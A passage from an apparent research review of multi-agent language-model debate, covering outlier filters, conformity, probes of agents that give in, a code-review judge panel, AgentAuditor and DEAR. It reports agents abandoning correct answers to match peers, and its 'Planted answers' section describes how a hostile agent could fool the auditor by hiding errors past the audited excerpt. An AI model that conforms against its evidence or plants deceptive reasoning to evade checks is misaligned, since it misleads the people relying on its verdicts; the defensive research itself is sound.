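If the filter blocks half of the messages and the other values stay the same, $\gamma_f$ is 0.2 and the critical value falls from 0.55 to 0.29. A team that withholds 40% of the time would recover without the filter but not with it. If the filter blocks three quarters of the messages, $\gamma_f$ is zero, and a small correct minority cannot grow even if every agent speaks openly. The numbers are only illustrative, but under these assumptions a filter makes a team less able to tolerate conformity.

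### Estimating withheld dissent from discussion logs

To estimate the rates in real teams, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for a public answer and a private answer in every round, using separate calls. They told the agent that no other agent would see its private answer. A round counted as a chance to dissent whenever an agent's previous private answer differed from the visible majority. They counted it as withholding if the agent publicly gave the majority's answer, and as internalization if its new private answer also matched the majority. They estimated $\gamma$ from how often agents facing disagreement moved from wrong to right, minus how often they moved from right to wrong. They then used a Bayesian method to find a range of plausible values for each rate and for $c^{*}$.

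In the main task, five agents on a hiring panel chose between two candidates by counting favorable findings. The shared briefing favored the weaker candidate, and the agents' private notes held the evidence for the stronger one. Agents could disclose one note per round for three rounds. Across nine models, discussion helped less when the withholding rate was further above $c^{*}$. Two outside benchmarks adapted to the same format showed the same pattern, and a third gave no clear result.

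Teams instructed to answer honestly, even against everyone else, had less withholding and gained more from discussion than teams instructed to value agreement and avoid friction. But telling agents to speak up didn't bring models that reason before answering below their critical value, because their private answers also tended to move to the majority's side. Turning reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested this way. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning protected right answers, but their models could solve each question alone, whereas most agents on the hiring panel lacked the facts to do so.

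The intervention closest to a filter in this work replaced each agent's public answer with the majority answer that agent could see. This nearly eliminated the gain from discussion in the four models tested. However, part of this result may come from the scoring. Teams were scored on their final public answers, and if those were also replaced, they would mostly repeat the initial majority regardless of what the agents had learned. The intervention also hid all disagreement, while an outlier filter would usually hide one or two agents.

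The estimates have other weaknesses. A round counts as withholding even if new evidence persuaded the agent, and in most such rounds with reasoning models, the visible evidence favored the majority. Mansuri and colleagues also found only limited support for the assumption that agents reconsider in proportion to the disagreement they see. The model predicted too few recoveries from a wrong majority because it leaves out the private evidence that agents disclose.

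### Agents that give in but keep the original premise

The private answers in those experiments were still answers to a prompt. In *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), Ni and Zou looked for signs of disagreement inside the models instead. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" To answer "Madrid", a model must first identify Spain. Three scripted peers then gave a wrong answer that fits a different intermediate step, such as "Rome" for Italy, and the agent answered again.

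The peers never mention Spain, so any trace of it inside the model at that moment comes from the model's own processing of the question. Ni and Zou looked for such traces with a probe called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and the lens estimates which words the activity in a given layer makes the model more likely to produce later. Ni and Zou measured how often the original intermediate step was among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of more than 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated item. A reading of 0.85 means the original step's rate was 85 percentage points higher than the unrelated item's.

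They also repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden, by replacing it in the transcript with a note that the agent had submitted one. The readings in the table are for agents that gave in:

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Reading | Gave in, own answer hidden | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
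| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still clearly represented their original premise. Llama barely did so while its first answer was visible, but did so once that answer was hidden. Its high rate of giving in is hard to compare with the other models' rates because it used a different prompt format.

A positive reading shows that the model is still working out the premise behind its first answer, perhaps afresh from the question, while it states another. It does not show that the agent still believes the first answer. A low reading, in turn, does not show that the agent was persuaded. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the readings in three models fell almost to zero, although nothing had persuaded the agents. The size of the effect also depends on the cutoff. Using the top 10 entries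 instead of the top 100 reduced the reading to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. The test covers only facts that a model could complete at every step, 3% to 9% of the collection.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the original premise could still affect the answer by pushing the model's internal activity toward it. The first answer became the most likely again in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed toward an unrelated premise. The same push had essentially no effect in Gemma or Llama. So in the Qwen models, at least, some agents that joined the majority could still return to their original answer.

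For a filter, this means the size of a majority can overstate how much its members agree. But when real agents debated, a vote based on readings of their internal states was slightly less accurate after the first round than a vote on their stated answers, in all four models.

### What an agent can see of its own past

The jump from 8% to 89% in Qwen3.5-4B matters for how a filter removes messages. If all agents read one shared transcript and the filter deletes the dissenter's message from it, the dissenter may no longer see its own answer. In three of the four models, agents were more likely to give in when they couldn't see their own answers. A filter could avoid this by hiding the message from other agents while keeping it in the sender's own history.

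Replacing a suspected agent with a fresh copy, as DynaTrust does, creates a similar risk. The copy has no earlier answer to stick to, and it may see the majority's answer before it forms one. When Ni and Zou removed the agent's first turn, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 62% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B 77% of the time. Llama's rate again moved in the opposite direction, falling from 90% to 60%. These comparisons were exploratory, and none of them involved a filter.

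### Right and wrong minorities in logic puzzles

Scripted peers never change their minds, so these experiments can't show how a dissenter affects a majority. Wu, Li and Li studied real debates, mostly among three agents, in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (November 2025). The agents solved puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and some may do either. They debated one character at a time and revised their answers after each exchange.

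Agents that started in a right majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Those that started in a wrong majority recovered 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These figures cover only agents in the majority. The recovery rates also appear to combine cases where all three agents were wrong with cases where the third was right, so they don't show how much a correct dissenter helped.

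Agents in a correct minority kept their answers more readily than agents in a wrong minority corrected theirs. A correct dissenter therefore often remains available to persuade the others. But Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a general attachment to first answers, which also leads wrong dissenters to keep theirs.

Agents rarely switched from a wrong majority's answer to the right one, but of all the changes in the debates, these switches had the strongest positive association with final accuracy. This is partly because a single switch can turn a wrong vote among three agents into a right one.

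In these debates, final accuracy was about 8.5 points higher on puzzles that began without a clear majority, after adjusting for other measured factors. When a strong agent started in the minority, the team agreed less during the debate but was no less accurate at the end. These results cover only one kind of puzzle, with a definite solution, and some of the accuracy may come from the stronger model that broke ties.

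### How filtering and conformity could reinforce each other

These results suggest a possible feedback loop. When a filter isolates one correct dissenter, the agents that shared its answer have one fewer peer agreeing with them. If one of them then joins the majority, the remaining dissenters stand out more, and the filter is more likely to isolate them in the next round.

BlindGuard's scoring formula shows how this could happen. In the earlier five-agent example, the two agents that dissented together had anomaly scores only 0.10 above the majority's. If the filter isolates one of them and rescores the remaining four agents, the other dissenter's gap grows to 0.25. If one of the two instead gives in and writes like the majority, the gap grows to 0.30. In both cases, the remaining dissenter looks more suspicious even though its answer hasn't changed. In defenses that lower an agent's weight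 after each disagreement, the loop could also continue into later questions.

The loop would be weakest among large models, which seldom gave up answers they could reach alone. It would be strongest when the two sides are close in size or when agents depend on one another for evidence. Training agents to resist wrong peers might also weaken it. The loop would not explain every loss of dissent. Ni and Zou point out that some apparent conformity occurs even when the wrong answer isn't attributed to any speaker.

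The loop remains an inference, because none of these four studies of language models ran the same team with and without an outlier filter and counted how many remaining agents gave up a right answer. The experiments support the separate steps to different degrees, but they do not show how often the steps follow one another in a working team.

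## A code-review panel whose dissent vanished before the check

A team can lose its dissenters even if no filter removes them. Shu followed seven model judges through a blind vote and three rounds of debate, and measured how much disagreement was left for an outside check to act on. Almost none remained after the first round of debate. The panel's decisions barely became more accurate, but the doubtful ones now looked as certain as the rest, as they do after a filter deletes a dissenting answer.

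### The blind vote

The judges came from seven providers and included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They labeled 600 programs, written by seven other models, as correct or incorrect. Shu determined the right label by running each program against the full set of tests for its problem. A separate verifier ran only a fixed fifth of the tests and voted according to whether the program passed them.

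In the blind round, no judge saw another's verdict. In each later round, every judge saw the other six judges' previous verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again. The verdicts were anonymous and appeared in random order.

The blind majority was right on 82.2% of the programs. It was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs with a 4–3 split and 85.5% of the others. A verdict has only two options, so whenever the majority is wrong, every dissenter is right. The three outvoted judges were therefore right on 34 of those 98 programs.

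### One round of debate

Shu dropped a program as soon as a judge gave an unreadable reply, so the table covers the 291 programs for which every reply in every round was readable.

| Round | Unanimous votes | 4–3 splits | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
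| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Accuracy rose slightly because the panel corrected its decisions on two programs and changed no correct decision to a wrong one. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After the third round, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and the panel was unanimous on all of them.

Most of the dissent that disappeared was mistaken. The blind vote split on 176 of the 291 programs, and the majority was right in 160 of those splits, so a judge that joined it usually moved from a wrong verdict to a right one. The dissenters were right in the other 16, and at least 14 of those ended in a unanimous wrong verdict. In one debate, a judge that had found a real bug dropped its objection, citing the other reviewers' verdict rather than anything in the code.

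Shu correctly stresses that members had dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors, but dissent was so common in this group that it was a weak warning. The majority was wrong in 9.1% of the split votes and 7.0% of the unanimous ones. Rechecking all 176 split votes would have found 16 errors, compared with 14 or 15 from rechecking 176 programs chosen at random. The closeness of the vote was a better warning, at least among the full 600 programs, where 4–3 majorities were wrong more than twice as often as other majorities.

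### Why one vote matters only in a close split

Shu's verifier replaced one judge, so it had one of seven votes. Such a verifier can change an odd-sized panel's decision only if the majority leads by exactly one vote.

To see why, let $k$ be the number of judges, with $k$ odd, and let $s$ be the number who vote that the program is correct. The panel accepts the program if $s \ge (k+1)/2$. Replacing one vote changes $s$ by at most one. An acceptance can therefore become a rejection only if $s$ falls from $(k+1)/2$ to $(k-1)/2$, and a rejection can become an acceptance only if $s$ rises from $(k-1)/2$ to $(k+1)/2$. At both of these starting points the margin is

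$$|2s-k| = 1.$$

From any other starting point, $s$ stays on the same side of the line.

Suppose four of seven judges accept a program and the verifier rejects it. If the verifier replaces one of the four, the vote becomes 3–4 and the panel rejects the program. If it replaces one of the three who rejected the program, the vote stays 4–3. If five judges accept the program, even a verifier that never makes a mistake can only reduce the vote to 4–3, and the program still passes.

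The average change in accuracy is therefore

$$\Delta A = P(m=1)\,\bigl[P(\text{fix} \mid m=1) - P(\text{break} \mid m=1)\bigr],$$

where $m$ is the margin, a fix turns a wrong decision into a right one, and a break does the opposite. Shu let the verifier replace each judge in turn on each of the 291 programs, which makes 2,037 substitutions per round. Before the debate, eight of them changed the panel's decision, always for the better. They involved only two programs, each of which had four majority judges to replace. Ten programs had a margin of one, and eight of their 70 substitutions were fixes, so

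$$\Delta A = \frac{10}{291} \times \frac{8}{70} \approx 0.0039,$$

or 0.39 percentage points. After each round of debate, none of the 2,037 substitutions changed a decision.

An outlier filter can also prevent a verifier from changing a decision. If it removes one of the three dissenters from a 4–3 split, the vote becomes 4–2, and replacing one majority judge can at most produce a tie. If it removes two, the vote becomes 4–1, and a single replacement can't change the outcome.

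### How much the check was worth

The experiment is better evidence that dissent disappears than that checking early improves accuracy. Checking early corrected only two programs. The debate also corrected two, and if they were the same two, the panel lost nothing by debating first. Across all 600 blind votes, the verifier raised accuracy on the 4–3 splits by 5.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 12.6.

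Shu also let the test results override the panel instead of counting as only one vote. Before the debate, an override restricted to close splits raised accuracy by 0.69 points, or two of the 291 programs. After the debate, an unrestricted override lowered accuracy by 0.34 points because it corrected one error and introduced two. Three changes are too few to show that overriding a vote after debate is generally harmful.

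These counts also suggest a weakness in the verifier. If it overrode the panel wherever the two disagreed, it must have agreed with the panel on 21 of the 22 remaining errors. The verifier ran a fifth of the tests and apparently missed most of the errors the judges missed, which changing the timing would not fix.

A failed test is also stronger evidence than a passed one. The partial tests are a subset of the full set, so a program that fails one is faulty by the study's standard, while a program that passes them all may still fail other tests in the full set. A rule that overrides the panel only when a test fails would have made no wrong changes, whether applied before or after the debate.

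### How much of the agreement came from peers

The judges might have converged because they persuaded one another, because they conformed, or because they looked at the code again. To separate these causes, Shu repeated the first debate round under three other conditions, starting from the same blind votes. In one, the judges took a careful second look without seeing their peers' responses. In another, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications unrelated to the program. In the third, they saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasons. The table covers the 280 programs with readable replies in all conditions.

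| What the judges saw | Unanimous votes | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind vote) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts and stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| No peers, second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Seeing the reasons added 4.3 points over seeing only the verdicts, with an interval of 0.7 to 8.1. Persuasion may not be the cause, since the reasons also made the prompts longer.

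Conformity to peers is therefore only part of the explanation. The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in all four conditions, so the presence of peers had little effect on how many verdicts changed, but it did affect the direction of the changes. When the peers' verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes still went toward the displayed majority. In the real debate, 96.3% did, though some of those changes would have happened without peers, because a judge that corrects a mistake on its own will usually agree with a majority that is mostly right.

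The control shows the effect of a second look alone, so the 79.6% does not mean that peers caused only the remaining fifth of the agreement. When judges take a second look and see their peers at the same time, either could be enough to change a verdict, and the experiment doesn't show which one did. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) offers some evidence that the two work differently. It tested whether a model had settled on its new answer before it wrote any reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B had done so in 65.4% of the changes it made after reading peers and 22.3% of those it made after private reflection.

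The effect of a second look also depends on the prompt's wording. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents hard multiple-choice questions. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, 37% of individual answers changed when the agents reconsidered alone. In a separate test, 8.8% of answers changed after a neutral request to answer again, and 16.7% changed after an explicit request to reconsider. Shu's prompt asked for a careful second look, so a plainer request might have preserved more of the original disagreement.

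The judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. On the 303 programs with readable replies in both conditions, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts in the real debate and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The seven judges ranked in almost the same order when their peers' verdicts were random. How often a judge switches therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the arguments it reads, and dissent from the judges that switch most often is the most likely to disappear before anyone can examine it.

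### The contested half that dropped out

The study's main weakness is that 309 of the 600 programs dropped out because of unreadable replies, and contested programs were more likely to drop out. Of the 277 that dropped out in the first debate round, 31.1% had begun with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others. Only ten of the 98 programs that began with a 4–3 split were among the 291 left at the end.

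Shu accounted for this by comparing the same programs across rounds. Comparing all 600 blind votes with the survivors' later votes would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. But no comparison among survivors can show what debate does to the hardest cases. Judges might hold out longer on those cases, or give in more easily because they are less sure.

Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 early losses. Without its votes, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so that judge does not explain the result. However, the recalculation covers 298 programs, only seven more than before, so it restores few of the contested cases.

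Two repetitions of the first debate round ended with 94.0% and 95.3% unanimity. A smaller check on 141 mathematics problems gave similar results. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, all ten 4–3 splits disappeared, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven. That check did not repeat all the controls. The main study also limited judges to 400 tokens per reply, roughly 300 words, which may have cut off arguments that would have kept a dissenter from changing position or persuaded the majority.

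### Debate can also correct the majority

Other experiments found many more corrections than the two in these 291 programs, so the low count here may not be a reason to skip debate altogether. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran debates among three copies of the same model on multiple-choice questions. In 6,525 of these debates, keeping the first vote would have prevented 251 changes from a right majority to a wrong one, but it would also have undone 804 changes from wrong to right, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points.

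The evidence is mixed on whether the gains come from the peers. In twelve settings, Li and colleagues found that private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate if tied votes counted as wrong. With partial credit for ties, debate ranged from 1.6 points better to 0.4 points worse. Hao and colleagues found that a majority vote was right on 77.35% of questions after either private reflection or full debate, but debate used 57% more tokens. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten small open models and found that debate did no better than private correction while using two to three times as much compute.

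Hao and colleagues also measured how much a correct dissenter helps through debate alone. They showed GPT-4o sets of four peer answers, varying how many were right. It answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, and 61.2% when two were. One right answer against three wrong ones therefore helped a little, but adding a second helped far more.

### Checking before the agents talk

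Shu's results support having each agent answer alone, saving those answers, and running an outside check on the disputed cases before the agents see one another's answers. The system has to save the answers before the agents reconsider them, even privately, because reconsideration without peers also removed most of the disagreement. The agents can still debate afterward, and the debate may go better if they can read the result of the check. If they later become unanimous, a reviewer can still look up how divided they were at the start.

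Li and colleagues provide some evidence that early disagreement is worth recording. In 1,365 debates that began with a correct majority, the amount of initial disagreement predicted which majorities would later turn wrong with an AUC of 0.878. Early disagreement also came before many useful corrections, so reviewers can use it to decide where to check but not which side to believe.

Unanimous answers also need some checking. As Kurni points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), agents can share a mistake, for instance by relying on the same faulty source. All nine models in Kohli's panel were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. On one of the science questions, all four calculated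 the energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. Because none of the models dissented, a check triggered by disagreement would have missed the error.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, built a system that checks both disputed and shared answers. A model attempts a long office task ten times, and then the same model, in a new session with access to the source files, investigates the claims on which the attempts differ. Another session looks for errors in the claims they share. In an illustrative case, two attempts give revenue as 100 million, a figure taken from a draft, and one gives 120 million, taken from the final report. The session investigating the disputed figure finds that the final report replaced the draft, so the lone attempt is right. The other session finds that all three attempts gave the wrong currency.

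Claude Opus 4.8 attempted banking, legal and consulting tasks ten times each, and 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. So in roughly a quarter of the disagreements, at least one attempt had the right value but a vote would have picked a wrong one.

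Using this system to choose among the attempts raised average scores over a single attempt by 4.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Correcting the chosen attempt brought the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. A verifier with the same files and tools, but without the separate checks and the stored advice on common errors, achieved only about half the gain from selection. Zhang and colleagues did not compare checking before a debate with checking after one, so the case for checking first still rests mainly on Shu's panel.

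A check that finds good evidence should also count for more than one vote. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model the final decision as a sum of votes, the model's initial leaning and evidence from verification, all measured in the same units. A correct minority wins only if its advantage in evidence exceeds the wrong side's combined lead in votes and initial leaning. If the model has no initial leaning, a minority of three among seven needs evidence worth slightly more than one vote, while a lone dissenter needs evidence worth more than five. A failed test that proves a program faulty should be worth that much, but Shu's substitution rule capped its influence at one vote.

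Checking every disputed case may be impractical, since the blind panel split on 60% of the programs in the group of 291. Checking only the 4–3 splits would have reduced the number to ten. But the minority was correct on 16 programs in that group, so this would have missed at least six programs where only one or two judges were right.

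## Comparing the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting votes

Running tests or opening source files can settle some disputes, but in many the only evidence is the agents' own reasoning. AgentAuditor, the system from *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, replaces the final vote with a model that compares the agents' arguments at the point where they diverge. No agent is excluded, so the model receives a lone dissenter's reasoning along with everyone else's.

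### From separate transcripts to one tree

The system works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each agent's reasoning into short steps, each containing one calculation or one claim.
2. An encoder turns every step into a vector, and the system arranges the steps in a tree. It compares an agent's next step with the steps that already continue the same path. If the cosine similarity to the closest one reaches a threshold $\tau$, the two steps merge. Otherwise the new step starts a branch of its own.
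3. Wherever a path divides, the auditor receives the shared steps up to that point, the next few steps of each branch, and a record of which agents took each branch.
4. The auditor checks facts and arithmetic, logic, and the conditions stated in the problem. It then returns its choice of branch, a confidence score and a reason.

BlindGuard also compares sentence vectors, but it cuts off the agent whose vector is farthest from the rest, whereas AgentAuditor uses distance only to choose where to look.

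Suppose 130 pupils and 10 teachers go on a trip. Each bus seats 40 people and costs $300, and four agents work out the total cost.

| Step | Agents A, B and C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 + 10 = 140 people | Same |
| 2 | 140 ÷ 40 = 3.5 buses | Same |
| 3 | 3.5 × $300 = $1,050 | Half a bus is impossible, so 4 buses |
| 4 | – | 4 × $300 = $1,200 |

A vote selects $1,050 by three to one. In the tree, the three answers with the same mistake form a single branch, so the auditor compares two arguments instead of four answers. It can take the first two steps as given and only has to detect that the $1,050 answer depends on hiring half a bus, which is impossible.

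Merging can also combine a wrong step with a correct one. If agent D had mistakenly written "140 ÷ 40 = 3.25", that step would differ from the correct one by a couple of digits, and their vectors might be similar enough to merge. The tree would then hide where the mistake happened.

The AgentAuditor paper gives a real example from the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K. Six friends each eat 6 slices of cheese pizza and 4 of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8. One agent added the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas, which ignores the difference in slices per pizza. Another counted Kate as a seventh eater, though the problem never mentions any slices for her. The auditor rejected each error at a different fork, leaving the right answer of three pizzas of each kind. The two wrong agents made different mistakes, so the example is better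 evidence that the auditor can check steps than that it can resist a shared error.

An early mistake by the auditor would discard the right answer for good. If it chose correctly at 90% of forks, the right path through two forks would survive 81% of the time. The system therefore commits to a branch only when the auditor's confidence reaches a set level. Otherwise it keeps several branches open, and the auditor later compares the surviving solutions in full. Removing this option lowered accuracy. A later version of the paper also describes falling back to the majority's answer when the auditor is unsure, in which case a correct dissenter would be outvoted.

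### Training the auditor against majority cues

The developers give the auditor the support counts as a hint. They argue that an ordinary instruction-following model relies on the counts too heavily and favors the better-supported branch even when it is wrong. To correct this, they use a form of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other.

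The training pairs come from past debates with known answers in which only a minority of agents was right. Each pair is built at the first fork between the path to the right answer and the path to the majority's answer. The input is what the auditor would normally receive at that fork, including the misleading support counts. In the preferred response, the auditor chooses the branch that leads to the right answer, and in the rejected response, it chooses the majority's branch. In the bus example, the input would show three agents behind "3.5 × $300" and one behind "4 buses", and the auditor would choose "4 buses" in the preferred response.

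For each response, take the probability that the auditor in training gives to it and divide by the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. Call this ratio $r_w$ for the preferred response and $r_l$ for the rejected one. The training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{r_w}{r_l}\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference counts. If the two models start out identical, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred response four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to 0.12. The loss therefore rewards a shift toward the correct minority, measured from where the model began.

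This design risks replacing a bias toward the majority with a bias against it. The less popular branch is right in every pair, so the auditor could reduce its loss by learning to distrust large groups without examining any reasoning. Hiding the support counts would more directly stop the auditor from relying on them, but the February 2026 tests of individual components did not include that variant.

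The developers compared their method with standard preference training, whose examples more often favor the majority. Their method did better in all four debate systems tested, by an average of 1.7 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on AMC, a set of competition math problems. But the auditor with standard training already beat a majority vote by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 3.3 on AMC, so more than half of the gain over voting didn't depend on the minority-correct pairs.

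The training does not change the debaters. If a correct dissenter gives in before the final round, the auditor may have no separate branch to find.

### Accuracy over all questions

The main experiment used five existing multi-agent discussion systems, usually with three agents and three rounds, and changed only how each picked its final answer. Averaged over the five systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote and 1.9 points more accurate than a model judge that read the agents' full reasoning. In the plain debate system, for example, the vote averaged 56.3%, the judge 58.1% and AgentAuditor 59.9%.

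The gain over voting was largest on the mathematics benchmarks, at 4.8 points on AMC, 4.2 on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, it was 1.3 points.

The comparison with the judge does not isolate the effect of the tree, because the auditor also had preference training and the developers do not report results for a judge with the same training and no tree. The judge also wrote only 64 tokens per question on average, about 50 words, which leaves little room to check a calculation. AgentAuditor wrote 105 tokens but needed about half as much input, because it read short excerpts around each fork. In total, it used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge.

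### When the majority is right and when it is wrong

An average gain of 3.2 points combines answers the auditor rescued with answers it spoiled. The developers also measured the two separately, which most of the work on filters described earlier does not do:

| Cases | Majority vote | AgentAuditor | Model judge | Solving the problem again | Smallest number of cases that fits AgentAuditor's figure |
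|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, minority right | 0% | 65.35% | 6.70% | 34.65% | 101 |
| GSM8K, majority right | 100% | 97.28% | 89.60% | 76.87% | 147 |
| AMC, minority right | 0% | 81.82% | 72.73% | 3.64% | 11 |
| AMC, majority right | 100% | 91.67% | 83.33% | 75.00% | 12 |

The way the cases were sorted determines the vote's scores. AgentAuditor recovered most of the correct minority answers and overturned few correct majority answers. Its 97.28% score is also evidence that training on minority-correct pairs did not simply teach it to oppose the larger group, at least on GSM8K.

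The developers do not report the number of cases, so the last column is inferred from the percentages. The inferred counts are plausible for GSM8K. The benchmark has 1,319 test questions and the vote got more than 1,000 right, so the 147 majority-correct cases are probably only those with a dissenter. AgentAuditor would have corrected 66 wrong answers and changed 4 right answers to wrong ones. That is a net gain of 4.7 points over the whole test, which fits the gains of about 3 to 5.5 points across the five systems.

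The AMC percentages are much weaker evidence. The problems probably came from Hugging Face's *AIMO Validation AMC*, a public set of 83 problems from the 2022 and 2023 contests. AgentAuditor's developers do not name their source, but one of their majority-vote scores, 19.28%, matches 16 out of 83. If the counts are the smallest that fit the reported percentages, AgentAuditor recovered 9 of 11 correct minorities and the judge recovered 8, a difference of one problem. A 95% interval around 9 of 11 runs from about 52% to 95%.

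Two of the comparison figures look like misprints. One is the 6.70% of correct minorities that the judge recovered on GSM8K. At that rate, and keeping 89.60% of correct majorities, the judge would beat the vote only if correct minorities outnumbered correct majorities by more than three to two, yet it beat the vote on GSM8K in all five systems. AgentAuditor's reported lead over the judge in minority-correct cases, roughly 9 points on both benchmarks, also implies about 56% for the judge on GSM8K. The judge may therefore have been far better at recognizing correct dissent than the table suggests. The other suspect figure is the 3.64% for solving AMC problems again, which doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 11 and could be a misprint for 36.4%, or 4 of 11.

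Separate figures let a developer estimate whether an auditor would help a different team. Consider disputes in which either the majority or a minority has the right answer. Let $p$ be the share in which the minority has it, $q_{\text{min}}$ the auditor's accuracy in those cases, and $q_{\text{maj}}$ its accuracy in the rest. Compared with a vote, the net gain per dispute is

$$G = p\,q_{\text{min}} - (1-p)(1-q_{\text{maj}}).$$

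The gain is positive whenever the minority is right in more than 4% of disputes at AgentAuditor's GSM8K rates, or more than about 9% at its AMC rates. The three-model panel described earlier had a correct minority in 21% of its splits on GSM8K, so an auditor this accurate would have helped there. That panel's own classifier, which relied mostly on debate behavior, recovered a similar share of the correct minority answers.

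### Small agents and checkable steps

All the agents were Llama or Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and teams of stronger agents made fewer errors for AgentAuditor to correct. On GSM8K, it added 3.3 to 4.1 points to teams of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points to teams of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already got more than 92% of the problems right by voting.

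With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, discussion systems using AgentAuditor hardly did better than the much simpler method of sampling several answers from a single agent and taking the most common. The simpler method got 88.6% right on GSM8K, while the four discussion systems tested got between 87.9% and 88.9% with AgentAuditor.

The benchmarks also suited the method. In most of the problems, a wrong step violates arithmetic or a stated condition, so an auditor can find the fault by reading. The smaller gain on MMLU fits this explanation because many MMLU questions depend on a fact, and an auditor that doesn't know the fact can't tell a true premise from a false one. The auditor came from the same model family as the agents, which makes shared gaps in knowledge more likely. If the auditor also failed to flag hiring 3.5 buses as an error, the tree would not help agent D.

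Model judges tend to approve too much, which matters here as well. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a center at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges recognized more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. AgentAuditor partly avoids this weakness because its auditor has to choose between branches and can't approve them all. But if both branches look fine to the auditor, the support counts may decide the outcome.

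### Planted answers

The February 2026 experiments did not include hostile agents. The wrong minorities that AgentAuditor rejected came from agents trying to solve the problem, and their mistakes were not designed to pass an audit. An attacker could write reasoning that appears to meet each of the auditor's criteria. In a vote, the other agents would outnumber a lone attacker, but AgentAuditor evaluates the attacker's reasoning and is trained to give less weight to how few agents support it.

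The auditor normally reads only a short excerpt covering a few steps past each fork, so an attacker could also evade it by making those steps valid and putting the error later. Once the system has committed to a lone agent's branch, that path has no more forks to trigger another audit. The auditor could likewise miss an error by an honest dissenter that makes one good step and then miscalculates.

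A rough calculation shows how often AgentAuditor could be deceived before it did no better than a vote. Suppose the minority is right in 20 of 100 disputes. At the GSM8K rates, AgentAuditor would correct about 13 of the vote's wrong answers and replace 2 of its right answers with wrong ones. Now suppose a hostile agent writes the minority's answer in the other 80 disputes. AgentAuditor would lose its advantage over a vote if it accepted 13 of these planted answers, or 16%. Wrong minorities in the GSM8K test, which weren't trying to deceive, succeeded 2.7% of the time.

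## Teaching agents which peers to follow

AgentAuditor compares arguments after the debate, when a correct dissenter may already have given in. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAR, a system meant to keep correct dissenters from giving in during the debate. DEAR leaves the language models unchanged and trains two small controllers. One selects which peers' messages each agent reads in the next round, and the other sets how much randomness goes into each agent's next answer.

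### What the controllers learn from

After each round, DEAR converts every agent's conclusion and reasoning into vectors and gives each pair of agents a similarity $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. For a team of $V$ agents, it then calculates

$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}},$$

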